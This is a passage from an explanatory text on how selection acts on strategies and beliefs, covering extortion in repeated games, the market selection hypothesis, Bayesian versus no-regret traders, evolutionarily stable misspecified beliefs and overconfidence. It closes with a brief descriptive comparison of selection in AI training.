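The partner can raise her payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. If she always cooperates, she gets about 1.91 per round and the extortioner gets 3.73. If she always defects, both get 1 in the long run. A partner who adjusts her play to increase her payoff will therefore end up cooperating, much as the flexible agents yielded to a committed type.

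Extortion works much less well as a trait in a population. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero and each earns 1. Suppose every agent plays every other, and one newcomer enters a population of N − 1 extortioners. If she earns g more than 1 against each of them, each extortioner earns 3g more than 1 against her and nothing extra from the rest, so its average gain is 3g/(N − 1). The newcomer does better whenever g is positive and N is above 4. Extortion can survive in a very small group, for the same reason as spite, but in a larger one even an agent who always cooperates can invade.

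Two 2013 replies to Press and Dyson reached this conclusion in more general settings. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that extortion is not evolutionarily stable and that extortioners evolve into less coercive players. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that large populations tend to move towards generous strategies. When a pair falls short of full cooperation, a generous player ensures that her payoff falls further below 3 than her partner's. She never outscores her partner, but she earns 3 against another generous player, whereas an extortioner earns 1 against another extortioner.

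Extortioners can be stable, however, if they can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves while exploiting everyone else. Adami and Hintze, who found this exception, expected the advantage to be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

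## Why accurate beliefs tend to win in markets, and the exceptions

Selection can act on beliefs as well as on strategies. In a financial market, a trader who forecasts well tends to take money from traders who forecast badly, and the more money she has, the more her trades affect prices. In 1964 Paul Cootner argued that prices would therefore move towards their correct values even if most traders began with poor forecasts. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis. It extends Friedman's "as if" argument about firms to investors.

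### Wealth shares that follow Bayes' rule

Suppose that in each round either A or B happens, and traders can buy shares in two tickets, which economists call Arrow securities. One ticket pays 1 if A happens, and the other pays 1 if B happens. Every trader reinvests all her wealth in each round and divides it in proportion to her beliefs, so someone who thinks A has a 60 per cent chance spends 60 per cent of her wealth on the A ticket. The traders' wealth adds up to 1, and the price of each ticket is the total amount they spend on it.

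Let two traders start with half the wealth each, and let the first believe that A has a chance of 0.6 and the second 0.5. They spend 0.30 and 0.25 on A, so its price is 0.55. If A happens, the first trader owns 0.30/0.55 of the ticket and ends the round with 54.5 per cent of all wealth. If B happens, she has spent 0.20 of the 0.45 that went on B, and ends with 44.4 per cent. In general,

new share = old share × (probability she gave to what happened) / (price of what happened).

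The price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 1.

Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities given new evidence, uses the same arithmetic. Imagine an observer who does not trade and thinks it equally likely that A's true chance is 0.6 or 0.5. After seeing A, she should raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5 per cent. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that in every round the traders' wealth shares match the observer's probabilities for their beliefs, and the price of A equals the probability she would give to A. The price can therefore improve as a forecast even if no trader learns anything.

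### How quickly the better forecaster pulls ahead

Dividing one trader's new share by the other's cancels the price. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's therefore rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after A and falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after B. If the true chance of A is 0.6, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round.

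The same number measures how far the second trader's belief is from the truth. If q_s is the true probability of outcome s and p_s is the probability a trader gives it, the relative entropy of her belief is

I(p) = Σ q_s × log(q_s / p_s),

summed over the outcomes. It is zero if she is right and positive if she is wrong. For any two traders, the log of the first one's wealth relative to the second's grows on average by the second's relative entropy minus the first's.

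A lead of 1,000 to 1 is a log ratio of 6.9, which takes about 340 rounds on average to reach at 0.020 a round. The table shows how long it takes on average to reach this lead when a trader who knows that the chance is 0.6 competes with traders with other beliefs.

| Rival's belief in A | Relative entropy | Rounds to a lead of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 340 |
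| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 1,400 |
| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 33,000 |

For small errors, halving a rival's error roughly quadruples the time the rival lasts. If each round is a trading day, a rival who puts the probability at 0.59 lasts for more than a century. Luck also matters in the short run. A rival who puts the probability at 0.5 has an 18 per cent chance of being the richer of the two after 100 rounds, and about a 3 per cent chance after 340.

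Now suppose that nobody holds the correct belief. One trader believes 0.5 and another 0.75, and they have equal wealth. The price of A starts at 0.625, close to the true probability of 0.6, because their errors partly cancel. But 0.5 has the lower relative entropy, so the first trader eventually holds nearly all the wealth. Selection therefore makes the price less accurate, moving it to near 0.5, because the second trader's error no longer offsets the first's.

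If several beliefs are equally far from the truth, the price may never settle. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.5, and one trader believes it is 0.4 and another 0.6. On average, the log of their wealth ratio neither rises nor falls, but its swings keep getting larger. Each trader in turn therefore holds almost all the wealth, and the price moves between values near 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why high returns are not enough

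The calculation so far assumes that traders divide their wealth in proportion to their beliefs. This maximises the expected logarithm of a trader's wealth, but some traders have other goals. Suppose a trader knows that A's chance is 0.6 but likes risk and always puts 80 per cent of her wealth on A. The relative entropy of that division is 0.105, so her wealth tends to shrink relative to that of someone who wrongly thinks the chance is 0.5 and puts half on each. A trader who maximised her expected wealth would do even worse, because she would put everything on A whenever its price was below 0.6 and lose it all the first time B occurred.

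Blume and Easley proved a general version of this in 1992. According to Sandroni (2000), *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, they found that if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader does this, the traders with the most accurate beliefs may not win.

High average returns can therefore mislead an observer about who will survive. In 1991 J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that overconfident traders, who take too much risk, could survive as a group, since a lucky few would grow rich enough to make up for the rest. To see how averages behave here, let traders bet at even odds on coins that land heads 60 per cent of the time:

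| Share of wealth on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average change per round | Typical long-run change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ×1.2 | ×0.8 | +4% | +2% |
| 90% | ×1.8 | ×0.2 | +16% | −25% |

The bolder bettors have more wealth on average, but only because a rare few get extraordinary runs of heads. Nearly every bold bettor's wealth shrinks towards zero.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use a similar betting model to show where the argument of De Long and colleagues fails. The argument assumes infinitely many traders, so some overconfident traders are always lucky enough to sustain the group's share of wealth. With any finite number of traders, however large, no one stays lucky enough forever, and the group's share goes to zero. An overconfident group with enough members can still look successful for a long time.

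### When accuracy decides who survives

The 1992 result assumed that how much traders saved was fixed. Sandroni instead let traders plan their saving and investment together, and found that if all are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those whose forecasts become correct survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. If total resources also stay within fixed bounds, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

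The argument holds even if traders do not bet in proportion to their beliefs. A trader with access to complete markets gives up consumption in circumstances she thinks unlikely in exchange for more in circumstances she thinks likely. She stops when a little more consumption is worth the same to her, per dollar, in every circumstance. Suppose two equally patient traders have done this, and only the first has correct beliefs. Over time, the first trader will have given the actual sequence of outcomes an ever larger probability relative to the second. The value the second trader gets from a little extra consumption must then grow without limit relative to the value the first gets from it. The first trader's value cannot fall to zero, because she cannot consume more than the economy produces. The second trader's value must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as her consumption approaches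 zero.

Impatience can cancel the advantage of accuracy. Write β for a trader's discount factor, which is higher the more patient she is. Traders survive only if they have the highest value of the survival index

log β − I(p).

Suppose one trader has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95, while a second believes the probability of A is 0.5 when it is really 0.6, and has a discount factor of 0.98. The second trader has the higher index (−0.040 against −0.051), so she eventually holds almost all the wealth and the price of A approaches 0.5. When traders maximise the expected logarithm of consumption, the discount factor is also the fraction of wealth they save. The second trader therefore saves 98 per cent of her wealth each period while the first saves 95 per cent, and this difference outweighs the first trader's better bets.

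Even traders who tie for the highest survival index do not all survive. Blume and Easley show in *The Market Organism* that, with at least four possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the others in the tie will vanish, because whichever outcomes happen to come up more often, one of the others has bet more heavily on them. The trader who vanishes may even have correct beliefs, if she is less patient than the others.

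Among equally patient Bayesian traders who all eventually find the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster and end up with nearly all the wealth. If one trader has two more unknowns to estimate than another, their wealth falls behind by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. A trader whose simple model happens to include the truth therefore outperforms one whose flexible model also includes it, even though both end up making nearly the same forecasts.

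### When traders cannot bet against a mistake

Real markets do not offer a bet on every outcome. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example in which two traders can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money each period. The realist expects this return, but the optimist expects the asset to triple their money. Both traders save more when they expect a higher return, so the realist saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. They earn the same return because they hold the same asset, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has less than 2 per cent of the total after ten periods.

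The realist knows that the optimist is wrong but cannot profit from it. She would like to sell a ticket that pays only if the asset triples in value, and the optimist would buy it, but there is no market for such tickets. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing ticket reverses the result, and the optimist disappears from the market. The original result also depends on how people respond to expected returns, since some would save less if they expected to earn more. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) notes Sandroni's finding that incomplete markets still favour traders who have correct beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of consumption.

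### Growth, and influence without wealth

Economic growth creates another exception, because total resources then have no fixed upper bound. Suppose a trader gets satisfaction c^δ/δ from consuming c, where a higher δ (always below 1) means her satisfaction levels off more slowly as c rises. If the economy grows at rate g, Blume and Easley's calculation adds δ × g to her survival index. The trader who believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 has a relative entropy of 0.020. If her δ is 0.5 and the economy grows by 5 per cent per period, the extra term is 0.025, which more than offsets that error. She then beats an equally patient trader with correct beliefs whose δ is close to zero.

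The trader with the higher δ wins because she is more willing to postpone consumption until the economy is richer. Economists often interpret δ as a measure of tolerance for risk, but Blume and Easley note that she would also win in an economy without risk.

Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, likewise finds that growth favours the less risk-averse when traders are otherwise alike. His traders also learn about the growth rate from a public signal, which some trust too much or too little. If all err in the same direction, the one with the smallest error survives. If they err in different directions, a trader who dismisses a useful signal as pure noise can outlast one who greatly overrates it.

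In 2006 the economists Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield questioned another assumption behind the hypothesis, that traders who lose their wealth also lose their influence on prices. They showed that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their share of wealth is negligible. Such traders may concentrate their money on outcomes that everyone else considers extremely unlikely, so they account for much of the demand for those bets.

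In the betting market, suppose traders with 99 per cent of the wealth correctly give a crash a chance of 0.1 per cent, while a pessimist with the remaining 1 per cent gives it a chance of 50 per cent. The price of a ticket that pays in a crash is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, which is six times its correct value. The pessimist barely affects the price of a ticket that pays if there is no crash. Her influence on prices disappears in this market as her wealth approaches zero, but it can persist in the model of Kogan and colleagues, where traders consume only at a final date. Evidence that irrational traders lose their money is therefore not enough to show that prices become accurate.

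### Bayesian traders against no-regret learners

Many traders today are algorithms, and some of them learn without keeping explicit beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian traders with no-regret learners, whose average regret approaches zero in the long run. A trader's regret is the difference between the log wealth she would have had under the best fixed division of her wealth, chosen in hindsight, and her actual log wealth.

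All traders face the same outcomes, so the hindsight benchmark is the same for all of them and cancels when we compare two traders. If they start with equal wealth,

log(first trader's wealth / second trader's wealth) = second trader's regret − first trader's regret.

A trader therefore survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. Low average regret is not enough. If one trader's total regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds and another's grows twice as fast, both traders' average regret shrinks to zero, but the second trader still vanishes.

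A Bayesian who considers a finite list of possibilities that includes the truth meets the survival condition. Suppose she starts with ten hypotheses about the chance of A and gives each a probability of a tenth. If she bets on her average belief, her wealth is the same as if she had split it equally among ten funds, each of which always bets on one hypothesis. One of these funds bets on the truth, so she is always at least a tenth as rich as a trader who started with the same wealth and knew the truth from the beginning. Her total regret therefore exceeds that trader's by at most log 10, or about 2.3.

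The best guarantees for no-regret learners allow total regret to grow as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If a learner's regret grows as half that logarithm, its wealth relative to the Bayesian's shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it would have about a hundredth of the Bayesian's wealth, even though its investments would by then be nearly as good.

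The Bayesian loses her advantage if her model is misspecified, meaning that her prior excludes the true hypothesis, because she can then never learn it. Her beliefs settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, and from then on she loses a roughly constant amount of log wealth per round. Any no-regret learner eventually takes over the market, however small the Bayesian's error.

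Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which one state had a true probability of 0.7. A Bayesian considered only the probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while a no-regret learner chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because it quickly settled on 0.8 while the learner was still experimenting. In the second half of a million-round run, the learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. An investor who needs to do well for only a few thousand rounds might reasonably prefer the Bayesian's approach.

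A correct list of hypotheses is not enough if the trader updates carelessly. Suppose she sometimes gives new evidence slightly too much weight relative to her existing beliefs and sometimes slightly too little, with errors that average zero. Her beliefs keep reacting to the latest outcomes and never settle, so her share of the market's wealth also falls toward zero when she competes with a no-regret learner.

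Sudden changes in the world cause a similar problem. If the chance of A is 0.6 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.4, a Bayesian who allows for both possibilities but expects the chance to stay fixed needs about another 1,000 rounds to change her mind. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of probability to every hypothesis after each update, so that none becomes too improbable to recover. Regret then stays bounded, with high probability, if the chances never change, and grows only logarithmically if they change a few times. If the prior may exclude the truth, they propose running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

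These results assume that no trader is large enough to take account of her own effect on prices, and that profits and losses compound. Where they don't compound, a slow learner who is paid a separate fee for each task may keep earning it indefinitely, even if a faster learner earns more.

### A model in which heuristic traders persist

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, argues that selection can preserve less rational traders because they and more rational traders benefit from each other. The paper divides a market into relatively rational traders and traders who rely on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. The shares of the two types follow the replicator dynamics. Each type does better when the other is common, because rational traders profit from the other type's mistakes, while their presence makes it easier to trade and keeps prices closer to their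 correct values.

In Zhang's numerical example, rational traders make up a share x of the population and have fitness 1.6 − x, after a cost of 0.4 for disciplined trading. Other traders have fitness 1 + 0.6x. The two are equal when x is 0.375, and the population moves to that share from any starting mix of both types. If algorithms eliminate the cost of disciplined trading, the share of rational traders rises to 0.625. The other traders disappear only if rational traders have a cost advantage of at least 0.6.

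This coexistence follows from what Zhang assumes about fitness. In the betting market, traders with worse beliefs lose share on average, however rare they are. In Zhang's model, heuristic traders gain share when they are rare because the fitness equation includes a benefit to them from the presence of rational traders. The model does not derive that benefit from prices or trades, and Zhang does not estimate it from data. Blume and Easley had objected in 2008 that economists seemed to use the replicator dynamics in earlier market models out of habit, not because the rule described how traders learn from one another.

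The model gives a different result if each type of trader makes conditions worse for the other. The market then ends up with only rational traders if their initial share is above a critical level, and with none if it is below. Zhang suggests that AI trading could cause this change if many systems use similar data and models and so react the same way at once, as some quantitative funds did in August 2007.

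## How false beliefs can pay when others respond to them

In the betting market, a false belief could only cost a trader money, because her beliefs didn't change how anyone else traded. Among a few agents who watch one another, a false belief can work as a commitment, as the spiteful manager's preferences did. The belief can spread if its holder gains more from how opponents respond to it than she loses from the mistake.

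### A duopoly in which a mistake pays

The two firms from the section on stubborn bargainers each produce 4 and earn 16 if both have accurate beliefs. Production is free and the price is 12 minus total output, so a firm that expects its rival to produce q maximizes its expected profit by producing (12 − q)/2.

Suppose one manager is convinced that her rival will produce nothing, whatever it really does. She always produces 6, and a rival that has accurate beliefs and recognises her responds by producing 3. The price is then 3, so she earns 18 and the rival earns 9. She could have earned 20.25 by producing 4.5 against the rival's 3, so her mistake costs her 2.25. But the rival produces only 3 because it knows she will not cut back. The table gives the profit of the firm on the left.

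| Own manager | Rival is accurate | Rival is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 16 | 9 |
| Mistaken | 18 | 0 |

Two mistaken firms together produce 12, which drives the price to zero. If a share x of firms is mistaken, a mistaken firm earns 18(1 − x) on average and an accurate one earns 16 − 7x. The false belief therefore spreads until x = 2/11, where both kinds of firm earn about 14.7 on average, less than the 16 each earned when every manager was accurate.

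If accurate firms cannot recognise a mistaken one, a rare mistaken firm fails. Its rival still produces 4, the price is 2, and the mistaken firm earns 12 instead of 16. As with spiteful preferences, the advantage of a false belief depends on opponents recognising that the firm holds it.

### False beliefs that fit the evidence

A manager who sees her rival produce 3 every year has good reason to stop believing that it produces nothing. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study which mistakes can survive when agents learn. They apply selection to models, where a model is a set of beliefs that an agent considers possible. A misspecified model, as before, leaves out the truth. Their framework has four parts:

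1. Two groups with different models meet at random, and agents can tell which group an opponent belongs to.
2. Each agent adopts the belief in her model that best fits her data, in the sense of relative entropy. Each kind of opponent counts in proportion to how often she meets it.
3. She plays what this belief implies is her best response to each kind of opponent.
4. A group's fitness is the average payoff its members really get, which may differ from what they expect.

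Suppose nearly everyone uses one model and a few entrants use another. The resident model is stable if, whenever the entrants are rare enough, residents earn at least as much as entrants in every equilibrium. It is fragile if residents earn less than entrants in every equilibrium. If the comparison depends on which equilibrium the agents play, the model is neither.

He and Libgober apply this test to a duopoly in which entrants misjudge how strongly output affects the price. In the example above, each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Suppose an entrant is certain that it lowers the price by only 0.5, and uses market data to estimate the price at zero output. She produces 6, her accurate rival produces 3, and the price is 3. She concludes that the price at zero output would be 7.5, because 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. Given her beliefs and her rival's output, 6 is her best choice. Whenever she meets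 an accurate firm, the price matches her forecast, so she sees no evidence against her beliefs.

The table shows what rare entrants earn for different beliefs about the effect of output.

| Believed fall in price per unit | Entrant's output | Accurate rival's output | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 15.5 |
| 1 (true) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
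| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Even a small error in the right direction increases the entrant's earnings, and an error of one half increases them most. To be sure of invading, a model has to exclude something that the accurate model allows. Considering more possibilities is not enough, because if the entrant also considered the true value, there would be an equilibrium in which she learned it, produced 4 and earned 16.

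Another belief, which He and Libgober liken to the "illusion of control", does equally well. Its holder thinks the price is 6 minus half her own output, and that her rival's output has no effect on it. This is the price she would face if her rival always gave its best response, so against accurate firms her forecast would be right for any output she chose, and she would be wrong only about the cause. She produces 6 whoever she faces, because that output maximises her profit under this belief.

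Again, these invasions work only if agents can tell the groups apart. If they can't, both groups face the same mix of opponents. In a single game whose rules they can learn, accurate agents then choose the best response to that mix, so no other group can earn more.

### When only a learner can invade

An agent with a single fixed belief behaves like an agent with a fixed preference, so the indirect evolutionary approach already covers this case. Learning makes a difference when agents face several situations and the most profitable commitment varies from one situation to another.

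He and Libgober illustrate this with a game that has three actions and two equally likely situations, which the agents cannot observe directly. The table gives an agent's chance of success with each action when an accurate opponent responds as well as it can.

| Own action | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In their best equilibrium, accurate agents succeed against each other with probability 0.3 in situation A and 0.4 in situation B, an average of 0.35. An agent who always takes the same action averages at most 0.3. A fixed belief could instead lead an agent to vary her action with her opponent's, but every such belief has an equilibrium in which she averages at most 0.325. So no fixed belief is sure to invade.

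An entrant might have two possible beliefs, one for each column of the table. Under either belief, she thinks her success depends only on her own action. If she holds the first belief in situation B, she chooses the second action and expects to succeed 30 per cent of the time. She succeeds only 14 per cent of the time, as the second belief predicts, so she switches to that belief and chooses the first action. She ends up with 0.3 in situation A and 0.5 in situation B, and her average of 0.4 is higher than the accurate agents' 0.35. Both her beliefs are false, but learning lets her pick the more useful one in each situation.

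The general theorem has two parts. The first uses the commitment payoff, which is the most a player could get by committing to an action before her opponent responds. If accurate agents earn less than this in at least one situation, and the data distinguish the situations well enough, then some misspecified model can invade. The second part shows that, for some mix of situations, no fixed belief is sure to invade if no fixed belief, and no weighted average of the payoffs from several, matches what accurate agents earn in every situation. This requires the situations to differ enough. For example, if an extra unit of output lowers the price by 1 in half the markets and by 1.001 in the rest, an entrant who always believes it lowers the price by 0.5 still beats the accurate firms.

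Whether firms have to learn can change which mistake is profitable. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, considers firms that receive private but related information about demand. Some entrants overestimate how similar their rivals' information is to their own. When firms meet at random, these entrants earn more than accurate firms if they have to learn from prices how strongly output affects the price. If they already know this effect, they earn less, and firms that underestimate the similarity do better. Both results reverse when entrants meet only each other. Whether selection favours a bias can therefore depend on what agents have to learn and whom they meet.

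### Weak when rare, strong when common

A learner's beliefs also depend on whom she meets, so a model can perform badly when few people hold it and well when many do. He and Libgober call this stability reversal. In their example, two partners each invest 1 or 2 units in a project, and average productivity equals their total investment. Each partner receives productivity times her own investment, minus a cost of 5.5 if she invests 2.

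| Own investment | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and accurate agents always invest 1. The other group believes that productivity equals b times total investment, minus 6. They are certain of the deduction, although it doesn't exist, and use their data to estimate b.

Mistaken agents do worse than accurate ones against every kind of opponent. While they are rare, they mostly meet accurate partners. In such a match, the mistaken agent invests 2, her partner invests 1, and productivity is 3. She infers that b is 3, because 3 × 3 − 6 = 3. She therefore thinks that cutting her investment to 1 would reduce productivity to zero, so she keeps investing 2. She earns 0.5 and her partner earns 3. When she meets another mistaken agent, she also invests 2 and earns 2.5, less than the 3 an accurate agent would earn with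 the same partner.

When the mistaken agents are common, they mostly meet each other. Both invest 2, productivity is 4, and they infer that b is 2.5, which is a smaller overestimate. With a partner who invests 1, a mistaken agent now expects −2.5 from investing 2 and −1 from investing 1, so she no longer lets accurate agents exploit her. With another mistaken agent, she still prefers to invest 2. The mistaken agents earn 2.5 from each other while accurate agents earn 2, so an accurate newcomer now does worse.

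If random variation in productivity follows a bell curve, the mistaken agents are ahead whenever they make up more than about 43 per cent of the population. Below some critical share they die out. An experimenter who introduced a few of them into an accurate population would see them lose to everyone, and might wrongly conclude that they could never take hold. As He and Libgober prove, two fixed beliefs cannot produce this reversal in a single game. It also cannot happen against accurate agents if the mistaken agents think their best action never depends on what their opponent does.

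### Coarse reasoning in the centipede game

Mistakes about other people's strategies can also survive. In a ten-turn centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Each decision to continue adds 1 to their combined payoff, but a player who continues gets 2 less than if she had stopped when her opponent stops on the next turn. The second player gains by stopping at turn ten, so the first does better to stop at turn nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If both players predict each other's choices correctly, the first player stops on the first turn and both get nothing.

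In 2005 the economist Philippe Jehiel proposed a model of players who group an opponent's decisions together and track only the average. Suppose opponents stop only at the last of their five turns. A coarse reasoner assumes that they stop with probability 20 per cent at every turn. At turn nine she expects an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 2, so she continues, although her opponent is certain to stop. If everyone continues for as long as their beliefs allow, and each player is equally likely to move first, the average payoffs are as follows.

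| Own reasoning | Opponent is accurate | Opponent is coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 5.5 |
| Coarse | 3 | 4.5 |

Accurate players exploit players who reason coarsely but get nothing from each other. When three quarters of the population reasons coarsely, both kinds earn about 4.1. He and Libgober show that this share grows with the length of the game and the gain from continuing, and shrinks as the loss from being cut off grows. Here the mistake makes everyone better off than they would be if all players were accurate, whereas in the duopoly it made the average firm worse off.

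The prediction depends on the payoffs and on which equilibrium players reach. In some equilibria, coarse reasoners always stop immediately and never learn how others would have played. In a variant where a player gets nothing if her opponent stops first, accurate players earn more than coarse reasoners whatever each group's share of the population, even when play continues for as long as possible.

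### Which biases help in which games

*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) describes a bias as a rule that turns the opponent's real strategy into the strategy the agent believes she faces, without modelling how agents process data. In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to her distorted belief, and neither player could get a higher real payoff with a different bias. The paper also requires that beliefs move in the right direction when the opponent's behaviour changes, and that a player does not respond to a change she cannot perceive. Without both restrictions, the concept allows so many outcomes in large classes of games that it predicts very little.

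The manager who always produces 6 and the accurate rival who produces 3 are in such an equilibrium. Heller and Winter show that every game has an equilibrium of this type, with one stubborn and one accurate player. The two players must come from separate populations, so that stubborn players never meet each other. In the duopoly, all managers come from a single population, so stubborn managers do meet, which keeps their share down to 2/11.

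Rigid beliefs can also protect a player. Two accurate, adaptable firms that produce 4 each are not in a biased-belief equilibrium, because either would gain by becoming the stubborn manager who produces 6. If a firm instead believes that its rival will produce 4 whatever the evidence, it keeps producing 4, and the stubborn manager earns only 12 against it. This rigid belief is correct in normal play and would be wrong only if an unusual rival produced a different amount.

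Wishful thinking, in which a player believes that her opponent's action is better for her than it really is, helps that player in two large classes of games. In the duopoly, a firm that underestimates its rival's output produces more, and the rival cuts back. But if both firms underestimate each other by 1 unit, each produces 4.33 and earns 14.4.

When sellers compete on price, wishful thinking can benefit both sides. Heller and Winter describe two shops at opposite ends of a street, whose owners charge 1 and earn 0.5 each if they judge each other's prices accurately. If each owner believes that the other charges 3 when the true price is 2, both charge 2 and earn 1. Neither gains by undercutting, because the bias in this example also leads each owner to match the other's price cuts.

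Selection favours pessimism in a less common class of games, in which one player responds to a more generous opponent by being more generous and the other responds by being less generous. Biased beliefs don't affect the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever a player believes about her opponent. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, biased beliefs may change what players do but not what they earn.

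Heller and Winter note that experiments have found both widespread wishful thinking and more cooperation in games that resemble price competition. These findings fit their theory, but people might also be optimistic for reasons unrelated to strategy. For a sharper test, they suggest asking subjects to predict the behaviour of both their own opponent and someone in the same role in another pair. If biases serve a strategic purpose, the second prediction should be more accurate.

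### Overconfidence in contests

A false belief may also spread even if opponents don't respond to it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009, published in *Nature* in 2011) models two agents who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Agents misjudge their opponents' strength at random, and may also overestimate or underestimate their own. Each agent claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger.

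Suppose r and c are both 10, and an unbiased agent meets someone who seems exactly as strong as she is. If she claims the resource, she gets 10 when the opponent stays out, which happens about half the time. Otherwise they fight, and she gets 0 if she wins and −10 if she loses. If she were equally likely to win or lose, claiming would be worth 2.5 on average. An opponent who claims is more likely to be the stronger one, which lowers the figure, but it stays above zero. She should therefore claim, even against some opponents who seem slightly stronger. The rule of claiming only when she thinks she is stronger makes her too cautious, and overconfidence corrects this.

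Johnson and Fowler find that when errors of judgement follow a bell curve, selection favours overconfidence if r is more than about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence if it is less. Unbiased agents prevail only when r is exactly at this threshold. Greater uncertainty about opponents favours a larger bias in either direction. If every error instead has the same size, overconfidence is the only equilibrium when r is more than 1.5 times c. When r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, overconfident and underconfident agents can coexist, and an unbiased population is also possible if errors are small.

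The model's main weakness is its fixed decision rule. An agent with accurate beliefs who claimed whenever she expected to gain would do at least as well as an overconfident one, since opponents in the model cannot see or respond to anyone's confidence. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues object in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that such explanations need to distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. An overconfident agent who claims at the right times has a biased belief but makes good choices. The model explains why selection might favour bold behaviour, but not why that behaviour should come from a false belief.

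Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their agents act as if they were calculating the expected value of a risky choice. They argue that overconfidence might have evolved instead of this calculation because it is simpler and faster. Whether it did depends on what kinds of minds selection had to act on, and the model does not address this.

Related work gives mixed support. In a simulation of war by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (*Fortune Favours the Bold*, 2011), overconfident states come to predominate. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, 2016) let agents deceive others as well as themselves. They find that bluffing brings a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm its holder. Anneli Jefferson questions the broader idea that people are overconfident where success brings large gains and failure brings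 only small losses. She argues that the theory is hard to match to the existing data and that some evidence contradicts it.

### Priors about opponents

Selection acts on a belief only through the behaviour it causes, so beliefs that cause the same behaviour are equally fit. Suppose one manager produces 6 units because she thinks her rival will produce nothing, and another produces 6 because she thinks the price depends only on her own output. They earn the same, so selection in this market will not favour either belief. If the government then introduces a tax of 3 per unit and their beliefs don't change, the first manager cuts her output to 4.5 and the second to 3. An observer could not predict this difference from their past success or behaviour.

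Agents from the same population need not share a prior either. When 2/11 of managers hold the false belief, about 30 per cent of random pairs contain one accurate and one mistaken manager. Selection maintains this disagreement, so in this case it does not justify the assumption economists often make that players start from a common prior and differ only in the information they have received since.

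False beliefs can also pay in bargaining. A bargainer who is certain that anyone she meets will accept a third of the prize behaves exactly like the committed types in the earlier model, so a third of the population ends up holding her belief. Flexible opponents do accept a third, so she is wrong only about people who share her belief.

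## How training selects strategies in AI systems

Three processes in AI development are called selection. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and gradient descent makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In population-based training, developers train many models side by side, replace weak ones with copies of strong ones, and slightly alter the copies. Developers also choose which trained models to release or build on.

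| Process | What varies | What carries over | What counts as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one model | The actions it tries | Its adjusted parameters | Reward |
| Population-based training | Whole models and their training settings | Parameters and settings copied from better models | Scores in tests or matches |
| Developers' choice | Finished models or saved versions | The chosen version, if later ones start from it, and the recipe behind it | Test results, cost, sales or anything else the developers value |

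Gradient descent can work without variation. When a model learns to predict the next word of a text, gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. In a population, an improvement has to arise by chance before it can spread. But gradient descent also moves in small steps from the model's current position, so it can get stuck in the same way as Alchian's grasshopper.

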